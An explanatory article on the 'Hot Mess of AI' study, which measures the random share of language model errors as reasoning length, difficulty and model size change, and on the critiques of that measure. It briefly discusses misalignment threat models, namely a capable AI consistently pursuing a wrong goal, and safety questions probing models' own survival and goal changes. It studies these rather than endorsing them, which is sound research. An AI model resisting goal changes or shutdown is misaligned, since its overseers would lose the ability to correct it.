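# How the random share of language model errors changes with reasoning length and task difficulty

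## Random and systematic error in repeated answers

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so asking the same question twice can produce different answers. The model's errors can therefore be systematic, where it gives the same wrong result each time, or random, where the result varies. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured the random share of several models' errors and reported that it rises when models reason longer, take more actions or face harder tasks.

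Suppose two models each answer the same multiple-choice question ten times. The options are A to D, and B is correct. The first model picks C every time. The second picks A three times, B twice, C three times and D twice. The first model is never right and the second is right no more often than a blind guesser, but only the first model's next answer can be predicted from a few earlier ones.

### Splitting the error

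The bias-variance decomposition from statistics separates the two kinds of error. Bias, the systematic part, is the error that remains after averaging a model's answers over many attempts. Variance, the random part, is the error that comes from single attempts differing from that average.

To put numbers on this, write each attempt as a row of four figures, one per option. An attempt that picks C becomes (0, 0, 1, 0), and the correct answer is (0, 1, 0, 0). The error of an attempt is the squared distance between the two rows: subtract option by option, square the differences and add them up. A correct letter costs 0 and any wrong letter costs 2. This measure goes by the name of Brier score. Now let y stand for the correct answer, f for a single attempt and m for the ordinary average of all the attempts. Then

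average of ‖y − f‖² = ‖y − m‖² + average of ‖f − m‖²

total error = bias² + variance

The equation is exact. The gap from the correct answer y to an attempt f is the gap from y to the average m plus the gap from m to f. Squaring that sum produces a cross term, which averages to zero because deviations from an average sum to zero.

The first model's average answer is C itself, so its total error of 2 is all bias. The second model's average answer is (0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2), which is a squared distance of 0.86 from the correct answer. Its attempts are an average squared distance of 0.74 from that average answer, and these two distances add up to its total error of 1.60.

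Hägele and colleagues built their study on the ratio of the two quantities, which they now call error-incoherence. For a set of questions it is

error-incoherence = (sum of the variances) ÷ (sum of the total errors)

A value of 0 means that all the error is systematic, and a value of 1 means that all of it is random. On the single question above, the first model scores 0 and the second 0.46. The second model's score is well below 1, even though its answers are scattered almost evenly over four options, because their average, about a quarter on each option, is still some way from the correct answer, and that gap counts as systematic error. Under the Brier split, a blind guesser among four options scores exactly 0.5.

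The formula sums variance and error across questions before dividing, so questions with a large error count for more. Suppose a model answers one question correctly nine times out of ten and gives the same wrong answer to another all ten times. The first question has an error of 0.20, of which 0.18 is variance, a share of 0.9. The second has an error of 2 and no variance. The average of the two shares would be 0.45, but error-incoherence for the pair is 0.18 divided by 2.20, or 0.08. The ratio therefore depends on how often a model is right as well as on how much its answers vary. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) later based their main criticism of the measure on this dependence in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*.

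### The logarithmic version

For the main multiple-choice results, Hägele and colleagues used a different split, based on logarithms of probabilities. Here the error of an attempt is its cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the attempt gives to the correct answer. (Their printed equation drops the minus sign.) With f[correct] for that probability, the split is

−average of log f[correct] = KL(y ‖ g) + average of KL(g ‖ f)

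where the first term on the right is the bias and the second the variance. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another: KL(p ‖ q) is the sum over the options of p × log(p/q). The letter g again stands for a kind of average answer, but a geometric one. For each option one averages the logarithms of the probabilities, undoes the logarithm, and rescales the four results so that they add up to 1. If all attempts agree, the results add up to 1 without any rescaling. The more the attempts disagree, the smaller the sum before rescaling, and the variance is exactly the negative logarithm of that sum.

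A one-letter attempt gives the other three options a probability of zero, so a wrong letter would have an infinite log loss. Hägele and colleagues therefore add 10⁻¹² to every probability and rescale before computing anything, which reduces the loss for a wrong letter to about 27.6. The table shows both splits for each model's ten answers in the example.

| Ten answers (B is correct) | Split | Total error | Bias term | Variance | Error-incoherence |
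|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C ten times | Brier | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| C ten times | KL | 27.6 | 27.6 | 0 | 0 |
| A 3, B 2, C 3, D 2 | Brier | 1.60 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| A 3, B 2, C 3, D 2 | KL | 22.1 | 3.5 | 18.6 | 0.84 |

The random share of the error in the same ten scattered answers is a little under half by one split and more than four fifths by the other. Changing the added constant from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶ would also change the last figure in the table to 0.79. A statement such as "most of this model's error is random" therefore means little without knowing which split was used. Comparisons within one split, such as between long and short reasoning, are more reliable, and Hägele and colleagues report that the KL and Brier versions show qualitatively the same trends.

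They also tried a third split, which counts only whether answers are right or wrong. The bias on a question is 0 if the model's most common answer is correct and 1 if it is wrong, and the variance is the chance that an attempt gives a different answer from the most common one. A different answer adds to the error when the most common answer is right, but can reduce it when the most common answer is wrong. The variance is therefore added on some questions and subtracted on others, so bias and variance no longer add up to the total error over a set of questions. Hägele and colleagues plot the two parts separately for this version and compute no ratio.

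All of these quantities require knowing the correct answer, but two simpler statistics do not. The flip rate is how often an attempt differs from the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Answer entropy measures how widely the answers spread over the options, and is zero when every attempt gives the same answer. In the example, the first model scores zero on both, while the second has a flip rate of 0.7 and an entropy of 1.37, just below the maximum of 1.39 for four options. Neither statistic distinguishes a model that always gives the right answer from one that always gives the same wrong answer.

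### One model, many attempts

In classical statistics, the randomness in a bias-variance decomposition comes from training. Statisticians train the same kind of model many times, on different samples of data or with different random seeds, and measure how much the resulting models' predictions differ. Each trained model gives one fixed prediction for each input. Hägele and colleagues instead take a single trained model and average over repeated attempts at the same task, so their variance measures how much one model's answers vary between attempts. It doesn't measure whether a second training run would produce a model that behaves the same way.

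The variance therefore depends on both the model and how it is run. Chatbot software has settings, such as "temperature", that control how often the random draw of tokens picks less probable ones. For the Qwen3 models, Hägele and colleagues used the settings that the developer recommends for reasoning (a temperature of 0.6, with the draw limited to the more probable tokens). A lower temperature would generally make the answers more alike without changing the model.

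The prompt is another source of variation. On the study's two academic benchmarks, Hägele and colleagues put a few worked examples before each question, using ten different sets of examples and making three attempts with each. If a model's answer changes with the examples, that change therefore counts as random, even if the model would answer any one version of the prompt the same way every time. For the safety questions, they repeated the same prompt 30 times.

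The classical formula has a third term, besides bias and variance, for noise in the correct answers. Hägele and colleagues set it to zero, which assumes that the answer key has no mistakes. Where the key is wrong, a model that consistently gives the true answer would appear to have a systematic error.

Thirty attempts per question is a small sample, but enough for this purpose. The average of a small sample is always somewhat closer to the sampled attempts than the model's true average is, so small samples understate the variance. Under the Brier split, with independent attempts, they understate it by a tenth for ten attempts and by a thirtieth for thirty. Hägele and colleagues checked how their estimates changed with the number of attempts and found them stable at 30.

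### The 2026 study

The study tests a conjecture that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of its five authors, published three years earlier in a 2023 blog post called *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. He wrote, "The more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behavior tends to be." This contradicts an assumption behind many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI, that a very intelligent system would pursue a single goal with great consistency. In a footnote he put the conjecture in statistical terms, predicting that when a highly intelligent AI fails to do what people want, the failure will come mostly from variance rather than bias.

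He acknowledged that his evidence was thin. It consisted of a small survey in which acquaintances ranked animals, people, organizations and AI models, and his impression that the misbehavior of language models depends on minor details of phrasing and on the random seed. He called for objective measurements to replace these opinions, and suggested measuring how well an AI model's performance holds up under small changes to the task or to the random seed used in training. Error-incoherence is a similar measurement, but it varies the prompt and the random sampling of tokens rather than the training.

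Hägele and his co-authors did the work in the summer of 2025 as part of an Anthropic fellowship program. They released the paper in January 2026 and published it at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They mainly tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family from the Chinese company Alibaba. All are reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, and newer generations have since overtaken them. Qwen3 comes in several sizes, up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the researchers could compare small and large models of the same design. They repeated that comparison with Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3 families.

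The study used several types of task. GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and MMLU is a much broader set on general knowledge, from which the study used 100 questions in each of 57 subjects. In SWE-bench, a model works as an agent, taking a series of actions on a computer to repair faults in real software. Automatic tests check the repair, and error is measured against a repair that passes every test. Safety questions covered matters such as the models' own survival or changes to their goals. Hägele and colleagues posed these both with fixed options and in open form. Because an open question has no single correct answer from which to measure bias, they could compute only the spread of the open answers, not error-incoherence. They also included the survey from 2023 and an artificial task in which small networks learned to imitate a mathematical optimization procedure.

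On the academic benchmarks, Qwen3 had to pick a letter. In the main results, Claude Sonnet 4 and the two OpenAI models instead had to state a probability for each option, which let them express doubt. This difference in format can greatly change error-incoherence. If a model has no idea which of four options is right and must pick a letter, guessing blindly gives it an error-incoherence of 0.5 under the Brier split and about 0.93 under the KL split. If it can state probabilities and gives each option 25 percent on every attempt, its answers never vary and its error-incoherence is 0. Hägele and colleagues ran the three models in both formats and found the same pattern in each, so the format is unlikely to have created the trend with reasoning length. However, the level of the Qwen3 curves is not directly comparable with that of the others.

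The study makes several claims that need separate tests:

- The random share of error rises with reasoning length. Hägele and colleagues report this across questions, where a model reasons longer on some than on others, and also between longer and shorter attempts at the same question.
- It rises with the number of actions when models work as software agents.
- It rises with the difficulty of the task.
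- Its change with model size depends on difficulty. As the Qwen3 models get larger, the random share falls on easy questions and rises on the hardest ones, though the authors describe the rise as noisy.

The claims about length and difficulty overlap because Hägele and colleagues used the length of a model's reasoning as a stand-in for difficulty. To compare model sizes, they grouped questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasons on them. This is a sensible stand-in, since accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. But when the random share is higher on questions with long reasoning, the cause might be the length, the difficulty, or something else that goes along with both. Comparing attempts at the same question is more informative here because the question's difficulty stays the same.

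Hägele and colleagues are more confident in some of their four claims than in others. In a public reply to a critic, co-author Sohl-Dickstein called the relationship with task length "extremely robust" and the one with model intelligence "complex". The blog post that accompanies the paper now has a heading describing the relationship with model size as inconsistent.

### From "incoherence" to "error-incoherence"

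The first version of the paper called the measure "incoherence". In February 2026, RobertM objected to the word in a post on the online forum LessWrong titled *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent is one whose actions do not fit together, whereas the paper measures the share of a model's error that is random. RobertM argued that the paper switched from one meaning to the other in its conclusions. He gave the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which rarely makes errors but counts as highly incoherent because almost all of its error is random. A broken model that gives the same output whatever the input counts as perfectly coherent.

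The arithmetic in both examples is correct, and Sohl-Dickstein agreed with the second. The examples arise because Hägele and colleagues deliberately chose a ratio, which does not reflect the overall amount of error, to study what errors look like separately from how often they occur. "Incoherence" was a poor name for this ratio, because most readers will take an incoherent system to be an unreliable one.

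One of the paper's authors conceded this in the comments under the post. The author wrote that the word had caused "a lot of confusion" and that a more precise name would be "cross-sample error-consistency", meaning whether a model makes the same errors on each attempt. The author also named two other meanings of coherence that the study had not examined: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single attempt are consistent with each other. If an agent followed a consistent but mistaken plan throughout each attempt, but a different plan each time, it would be coherent in the last sense and still have high error-incoherence.

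Another commenter pointed out that variation is sometimes the best policy. A good poker player has to be unpredictable, so a measure that counts all variation as error would give that player a worse score. The measure therefore suits tasks such as answering a question with one correct answer or making a repair that has to pass a fixed list of tests. On these tasks a perfect model would get the same result every time, and any variation in results means that some attempts failed.

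*The Hot Mess of AI* and the blog post about it were then revised. The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence" for the ratio, and the abstract in the conference's listing uses the same term without the hyphen. Sohl-Dickstein announced the changes to the blog post. He wrote that it now states throughout that the measure refers to the relative contribution of variance to error, and is separate from how the total error changes with capability and from how consistent a model is when it succeeds. He admitted that parts of the original post had been "sloppy" and took the blame. The formula did not change. The revised paper still says in places that models become "more incoherent" without a qualifier, but the word still refers only to the random share of their errors.

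RobertM's other main complaint was about model size. He argued that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments, and that the abstract gave too much weight to the exceptions. He did not make this complaint about reasoning length, and wrote that the paper "could have honestly reported a result" on the rise in incoherence with longer tasks.

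## Questions on which models reason longer

The study's main experiment compares questions on which a model reasons briefly with questions on which it reasons at length. For GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, Hägele and colleagues took these steps with each model:

1. They collected 30 attempts at every question and counted the tokens in each. The final answer takes up only a few tokens, so nearly all of the count is reasoning.
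2. They averaged the 30 counts, which gave every question a single reasoning length.
3. They sorted the questions by that length and cut the sorted list into equal groups.
4. They computed error-incoherence for each group.

For Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 alike, this value rises from the groups with short reasoning to the groups with long reasoning.

The relationship between reasoning length and the random share of errors is nearly the same for Qwen3 models of all sizes. If a small and a large Qwen3 model each average the same number of tokens on some group of questions, the random share of their errors is about the same, even though the large model makes fewer errors overall. Hägele and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicts error-incoherence from reasoning length and model size together. Length was a much stronger predictor than size on both GPQA and MMLU. The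 larger models did not reason noticeably longer or shorter than the smaller ones, so model size does not explain the effect of length.

The random share of errors can rise because variance goes up or because bias goes down. On GPQA, bias and variance both go up as reasoning gets longer, and the random share rises because variance grows by a larger factor. For example, if squared bias doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 and variance triples from 0.1 to 0.3, both grow by 0.2, but the random share rises from 33 to 43 percent.

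Variance grows faster than bias with reasoning length under the KL split, the Brier split and the split that counts only right and wrong answers. In the last split, variance is the flip rate, so a model departs from its own most common answer more often on questions with long reasoning, and that answer is also wrong more often.

Hägele and colleagues also counted the questions on which a model changes its answer at least once. They did this for repeated attempts with the same prompt, for changes in the most common answer when the worked examples in the prompt change, and for both together. Models changed their answer on a large share of the questions. However, this count is very sensitive to rare changes. A model that departs from its usual answer on only 2 percent of attempts would do so at least once in 30 attempts on about 45 percent of questions. The count therefore shows that variation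 is widespread but gives little information about how much of the error comes from it.

### What "harder" means here

Accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, so sorting questions by reasoning length also sorts them by difficulty. A second critical post on LessWrong, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, calls difficulty a "natural confound" of the main experiment. The post does not dispute that the random share of errors rises with reasoning length, but argues that the experiments do not establish what this correlation reveals about the models.

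GPQA questions have difficulty labels assigned by people, which might help separate length from difficulty, but the labels hardly predict how long a model reasons. Average reasoning length is about the same across the three hardest categories. Other models' reasoning lengths are a much better predictor. When one model reasons for a long time on a question, the others tend to as well, including models from different companies.

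So reasoning length tracks some property of the questions that the human labels mostly don't capture. This is not very surprising, because a question can require postgraduate knowledge and still come down to recalling one fact, while an undergraduate question may need a long calculation. The first would get the harder label, but a language model would probably write more on the second.

Reasoning length may also reflect how familiar a question is. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Palod and colleagues, which found that reasoning length often reflects how close a problem is to the training data more than how much computation it inherently requires. Models from different companies train on much of the same public text, so the same questions could be unfamiliar to all of them. That would also produce the agreement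 in length that Hägele and colleagues observed.

The survey also describes work by Shojaee and colleagues (2025) in which reasoning length first increased with problem complexity and then declined, even though the models had tokens to spare. If this happened often on GPQA, some of the hardest questions would fall into the groups with short reasoning. The decline cannot be the dominant pattern on GPQA, because accuracy there falls as reasoning gets longer, but it may make the groups differ somewhat less in difficulty.

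"Harder" in this experiment therefore means harder for current language models, as shown by longer reasoning and lower accuracy, not harder for people. Because the experiment measures difficulty only through the models' own behavior, "the random share rises with reasoning length" and "the random share rises with difficulty" describe the same result on GPQA and should count as one piece of evidence.

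### Length as a sign of uncertainty

There are two possible explanations for the correlation between longer reasoning and more varied answers. Reasoning could itself cause the variation, because each additional step is another random draw that may lead two attempts in different directions. Or the model's uncertainty about the question could cause both. A model that assigns about equal probability to several answers may reason for longer and also give different answers on different attempts. If uncertainty is the only cause, forcing the model to stop earlier would not make its answers more consistent.

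Research on uncertainty estimation, which tries to predict whether a given answer is right, offers some support for the second reading. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) tested six reasoning models that developers had trained from versions of Qwen2.5, so they could compare each one with the model it was trained from. They used ten sets of questions and three prompts. They measured AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer comes with longer reasoning than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 means that length does not help distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

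Averaged over questions and prompts, reasoning length predicted errors about as well as asking a model how confident it is, with scores within two or three hundredths of each other. Adding the two signals together worked better than either alone in 110 of 120 tests of the larger models. Length still helped predict errors after Devic and colleagues adjusted for problem difficulty and for one training method's known tendency to lengthen reasoning, so its usefulness doesn't come only from identifying hard questions.

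Devic and colleagues traced much of the signal to what they call forking tokens, which are points in the text where the model's probabilities are spread over many possible next tokens. Forking tokens are often words such as "maybe" and "wait". This finding fits both readings, because frequent forks suggest that the model is uncertain, and each fork is also a place where two attempts at the same question can diverge.

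The strength of the signal depends on the type of question. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested eight models on five benchmarks. The AUROC of length ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on mathematics problems with open answers, but only from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. He also disputes that the signal comes from training models to reason. On one set of mathematics problems, it was just as strong in models without such training, and one of those models, Gemma 3 27B, had the highest value. He argues that length is informative wherever it varies widely between problems, as it does in mathematics.

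Althoubi also found that words of doubt, such as "maybe" and "wait", add little to the prediction of errors once length is known. The count of these words predicted the smaller Qwen3 model's errors on mathematics problems with an AUROC of 0.807. After he removed the part of the count that length explains, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than chance. In a related check, Hägele and colleagues divided the number of times a Qwen3 model writes "Wait" by the length of its reasoning. On GPQA, they found no clear relation between this density and error-incoherence, which agrees with Althoubi's result, but on MMLU they found a positive relation.

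GPQA is a multiple-choice test, so the length of a single attempt is probably a weak guide to whether its answer is right. A clear trend can still appear across groups, because averaging over 30 attempts and many questions removes most of the noise. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) note that wrong answers are often longer and that many methods of estimating uncertainty implicitly rely on this. They therefore also tested their own method, which looks for signs of doubt in a model's internal states, while controlling for length. It still predicted errors better than established methods, which suggests that length captures only part of a model's uncertainty. *SELFDOUBT*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, calls length an inconsistent guide to uncertainty from one model to another.

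Most of this research shows that long reasoning goes with wrong answers. That is a finding about total error, which limits what it can explain about error-incoherence, the share of error that is random. If a model always reasoned at length and then always gave the same wrong answer, length would predict errors very well, but none of the model's error would be random.

Two studies of confidence bear more directly on whether longer reasoning causes uncertainty. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes experiments that suppressed or inserted certain phrases in a model's reasoning. Suppressing the phrases made the reasoning considerably shorter, but changes in length were not consistently associated with changes in confidence across models. If length caused uncertainty, shorter reasoning should have made the models more confident.

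In the other study, *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), models answered questions about images. Reasoning before answering raised their confidence on average, but among the answers they gave after reasoning, longer reasoning went with lower confidence. Both results make sense if reasoning tends to commit a model to an answer and the questions that leave it uncertain take longest. An effect of length itself would not easily explain both, since one would expect the two results to have the same direction. Neither study measured how much answers vary over repeated attempts, so the support for the first explanation is indirect.

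Uncertainty also does not have to produce random error. In the main results, Claude Sonnet 4 and the two OpenAI models stated probabilities, and a model that states the same probabilities on every attempt has no random error, however uncertain it is. The random share still rose with reasoning length in this format, so the probabilities these models state must change from one attempt to the next.

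### Whether the result is trivial

A commenter under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* asked whether the result was "trivially obvious". The commenter argued that models make more mistakes on more complex tasks, while there is no reason to expect consistent misalignment to increase with complexity, so the share of error that comes from mistakes must go up. Another commenter agreed that an increase with task complexity was not very surprising, but said that an increase with model size would be more surprising.

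The measure does not separate errors by motive, so bias can include ordinary mistakes as well as misaligned behavior. The argument counts only misaligned behavior as bias and treats mistakes as variance. If a model misunderstands a point of chemistry and picks the same wrong option on all 30 attempts, it has made an ordinary mistake, but the error is entirely bias. Practically all the bias on GPQA is of this kind, since there is no reason to think the models were pursuing wrong answers on purpose.

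More mistakes can therefore raise or lower the ratio. The table shows three models that each make ten attempts at ten questions and get 70 percent right. The correct answer is always B, as in the earlier example.

| Pattern of answers | Accuracy | Error-incoherence (Brier) | Error-incoherence (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B every time on seven questions, C every time on three | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| On every question, B seven times and C three times | 70% | 0.70 | above 0.99 |
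| On every question, B seven times and A, C and D once each | 70% | 0.80 | above 0.99 |

If hard questions affected language models the way they affect the first model, longer reasoning would come with many more mistakes but no random error. Whether they do has to be tested, and there is good evidence that language models often repeat the same wrong answer.

Althoubi summarizes two studies of the problem. Tan and colleagues (2025) drew fifteen answers to each question and looked for cases where all fifteen were wrong and meant the same thing. A standard method that detects errors by looking for disagreement between answers did slightly worse than chance on these cases, although it worked well on errors that varied. Ding (2026) studied GPT-4.1's answers to GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA. When more than 80 percent of the answers to a question agreed, the shared answer was wrong 48 percent of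 the time. That figure is rough because it comes from students' separate runs, which did not record the exact model version. Ding also found that some of the agreement came from the position of the options. When he shuffled them, the accuracy of the most common answer fell from 50 to 29 percent. A preference for one position produces a systematic error as long as the order stays fixed.

Althoubi's own experiment measured how often wrong answers coincide. He ran two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, each with reasoning on and off. The models answered every question eight times. For each question with at least two wrong answers, he computed the chance that two randomly drawn wrong answers are the same. If a model spread its errors evenly over the three wrong options of a GPQA question, this chance would be about 0.33.

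| Model | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.74 | 0.61 |

Althoubi found that wrong answers on GPQA-Diamond coincide about twice as often as they would if they were evenly scattered, and that they coincide more often when the model reasons. The increase appeared for both models on all five benchmarks. It also held in all nine comparisons when he kept only the questions that a model got wrong at least twice in both modes, so it doesn't occur merely because reasoning leaves a different set of questions unsolved.

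This need not conflict with the finding that longer reasoning goes with more random error, because the two results concern different comparisons. Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Hägele and colleagues kept reasoning on and compared questions that take more of it with questions that take less. Althoubi also measured variation only among wrong answers, so he did not count a switch between a right answer and a wrong one. Suppose a model answers B, which is correct, five times out of ten and C the other five times. Its wrong answers are all the same, so Althoubi's measure takes its highest possible value of 1, but its error-incoherence is 0.5 under the Brier split and 0.95 under the KL split. A model can therefore give the same wrong answer every time it gets a question wrong and still have a large random share of error on that question.

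The random share of errors could have fallen as reasoning got longer. Repeated errors are common on GPQA, and the share would have fallen if they had increased faster than random ones. The objection is right that the direction of the result is easy to accept in hindsight, because a model with no clear answer to a question is likely to give varying answers, and such questions are probably more common among the difficult ones.

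Mistakes in the answer key may also cause part of the rise. Hägele and colleagues assumed that there are none. Suppose there are two groups of 100 questions, with 10 percent of answers marked wrong in the group with short reasoning and 50 percent in the group with long reasoning. If the key is wrong on three questions in each group and the model always answers them correctly, those three account for 30 percent of the error in the first group and only 6 percent in the second. The error from these questions all counts as bias, so the random share could be no higher than 0.70 in the first group but could reach 0.94 in the second. A faulty key would make error-incoherence rise with length even if nothing else changed. It could not explain the whole result, because the flip rate also rises with length and does not depend on the key.

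## Longer and shorter attempts at the same question

A model's reasoning length varies between attempts at the same question. Hägele and colleagues used this variation to separate length from difficulty. For each GPQA question, they split the 30 attempts at their median length into a longer and a shorter half. They then computed error-incoherence over all questions, separately for the longer and shorter halves. Both groups include every question, so neither has harder questions. The reasoning budget, the user's setting for how much the model should reason, was also the same for both.

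Among attempts at the same question, the longer half had a much higher random share of error than the shorter half, for Qwen3 and the other models, while accuracy was nearly equal. In their blog post, Hägele and colleagues write that error-incoherence "spikes dramatically" when a model reasons for longer than its own median. Splitting coding agents' attempts by number of actions gave a similar result.

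### Why equal accuracy matters

When every answer is a single letter, the total error depends only on how many answers are wrong, so two halves with equal accuracy have equal total error. If one half has a higher random share, it must have higher variance and lower bias. In an invented example, 60 percent of the answers are right in both halves, so the total Brier error is 0.8 in each. If the random share is 0.3 in the shorter half and 0.5 in the longer half, variance rises from 0.24 to 0.40 and squared bias falls from 0.56 to 0.40. This reasoning is strongest for Qwen3, because models that state probabilities can have equal accuracy but different total error. Across different questions, however, bias and variance both rose with length.

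If the longer attempts had been right more often, their higher error-incoherence might have reflected their accuracy and not a wider spread of answers. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* illustrates this with made-up answers to a three-option question, scored with the original study's code. Two models each give the same answer eight times out of nine. The error-incoherence is 1.000 for the model whose usual answer is right, but 0.125 for the model whose usual answer is wrong and whose one other answer is right.

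Other research suggests that longer attempts are, if anything, right less often. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) collected 20 attempts per question from four models and compared the shortest, the longest and a random one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GPQA-Diamond.

| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
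|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 69.1 | 65.1 | 57.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 64.7 | 62.5 | 57.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 64.7 | 63.7 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 63.1 |

The longest attempt is 5 to 13 points less accurate than a random one, while the shortest is at most 4 points more accurate. Most of the loss therefore occurs in unusually long attempts. These make up only part of the longer half of a median split, so the two studies are compatible. On competition mathematics, the gap between the shortest and longest attempts is wider, at up to 34.5 points. A small loss of accuracy in the longer half would tend to lower its error-incoherence, so it would not explain the median-split result.

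One table from Hassid and colleagues suggests where some of the extra spread in answers comes from, although they measured accuracy rather than spread. They divided the GPQA-Diamond questions into three groups by how often each model succeeded. In the middle group, where the models were mostly right, wrong attempts were longer than right ones. QwQ-32B, for example, averaged 13,000 tokens when wrong and 8,900 when right. In the hardest group, right and wrong attempts were about equally long. A wrong answer to a question that a model usually gets right is a random error, so longer attempts in the middle group probably contain more random error. However, part of the gap in length may come from differences between the questions in that group.

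The median split also leaves two smaller differences between the halves. The longer half covers a wider range of lengths, because reasoning lengths have a long upper tail. For R1-0528 on GPQA-Diamond, the longest of 20 attempts was about 6,100 tokens longer than a random attempt, and the shortest was about 3,700 tokens shorter. If attempts of different lengths tend to end in different answers, a wider range of lengths will contain a greater variety of answers. Hägele and colleagues also used ten sets of worked examples in their prompts. If some sets encourage longer reasoning, the two halves contain different mixtures of prompts.

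### Whether long arguments can justify more answers

A critic on LessWrong accepts that the split controls for difficulty but offers another explanation of its result. The critic argues that, for many questions, a short plausible argument can support fewer of the options than a long one can. For example, the textbook formula for a physics question might give C in two lines, while A, B and D each require extra assumptions and corrections. Short attempts would nearly all end at C, and long ones would spread over the options. Short and long attempts could still be equally accurate overall, because the obvious answer is right on some questions and wrong on others. The pattern would then be caused by the questions, and the experiment would reveal little about the models.

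The median split cannot rule this out, because it holds the question constant but not the line of argument. Still, whether a flawed argument seems convincing depends partly on the model. A model that noticed the flaw would not choose the wrong option, however long the argument was.

Across different questions, the trend is nearly identical for Qwen3 models of all sizes, as one would expect if the questions determined it. But the slope differs between model families, which suggests that the models matter too, although the families also differ in how long they reason.

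A direct test would measure the questions separately from the models. People, or a model outside the study, could write the best case they can for each option in 200 words and again in 2,000. Judges who do not know the answer would then count the options with a convincing case at each length. If error-incoherence rises with length only on questions where this count also rises, the critic is right. If it rises just as much on the other questions, something about the models contributes.

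An attempt may also become long because it runs into trouble. A model might make a slip, notice that its result matches none of the options, and try several other approaches before answering. The slip would then make the answer less predictable, and the extra length would only be a result of the slip. This is the uncertainty explanation from the previous section, applied to single attempts.

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) supports this for some models but not others. The study took three attempts per problem and measured how much a redundancy score varied among the correct ones. The score varied more for DeepSeek-R1 and models distilled from it (trained on its outputs). The paper concludes that the same problem can produce a short, efficient attempt one time and a long struggle another. The score hardly varied for QwQ and Qwen3, and the paper regards length as a stable habit of these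 models. Yet Qwen3's longer attempts had more random error in the median split. Both findings can hold, because the redundancy study looked only at correct attempts, and struggling attempts are more likely to end in a wrong answer.

Hassid and colleagues also counted words such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively" as signs that a model was changing course. On GPQA-Diamond, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B averaged 173 of these words per wrong attempt and 92 per right one. In almost all cases, the difference remained among attempts of similar length, so changing course seems to be linked to error even after accounting for length. Althoubi, by contrast, found that such words add little information about error once length is known.

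### Raising the reasoning budget

In the median split, the model determined the length of each attempt. To measure the effect of length, a researcher has to vary it deliberately, most simply by changing the reasoning budget. Hägele and colleagues ran the OpenAI models on GPQA at low, medium and high settings, and Claude Sonnet 4 with budgets from 1,024 to about 16,000 tokens. Larger budgets raised accuracy. They also slightly lowered error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Total error also fell, so variance in those models must have fallen faster than bias.

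If length itself caused random error, the median split would suggest the opposite result. This result also counts against the LessWrong explanation, because if longer arguments can justify more options, the answers should vary more. But a larger budget had a small effect compared with the gap between the longer and shorter halves, and a budget is an imprecise way to change length.

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) tested how much the effort setting changes what two models write. On arithmetic, the average number of tokens was practically the same at low and high effort. On logic and relational reasoning, where the models already wrote more, the setting made a larger difference, though still a small one compared with the differences between tasks. The paper concludes that the setting works mainly as an upper limit. Raising a limit has little effect on attempts that would have ended below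 it. The accuracy gains on GPQA show that the budgets there had some effect, but companies do not publish how these settings work, and a larger budget might change how a model reasons as well as how long it reasons.

Hägele and colleagues conjecture that larger budgets probably help models backtrack and correct mistakes, which would reduce random error much as averaging several attempts does. The density of "Wait" in Qwen3's reasoning doesn't clearly support this, and they suggest that its link with random error on MMLU might reflect overcautious self-review. They also cite Feng and colleagues (2025), who improved accuracy by removing failed branches from models' reasoning, and infer that models are currently very ineffective at correcting their own errors.

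Product recommendations can be tested for consistency without judging their accuracy. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) repeated the same request and measured the overlap between two lists of recommendations, dividing the number of shared items by the number of distinct items across both lists. Going from low to high reasoning effort changed the overlap from 0.50 to 0.54 for one company's model and from 0.61 to 0.59 for another's. After allowing for noise, the paper attributes only about +0.005 and −0.015 of these changes to effort. More effort therefore did not consistently make the recommendations more or less alike.

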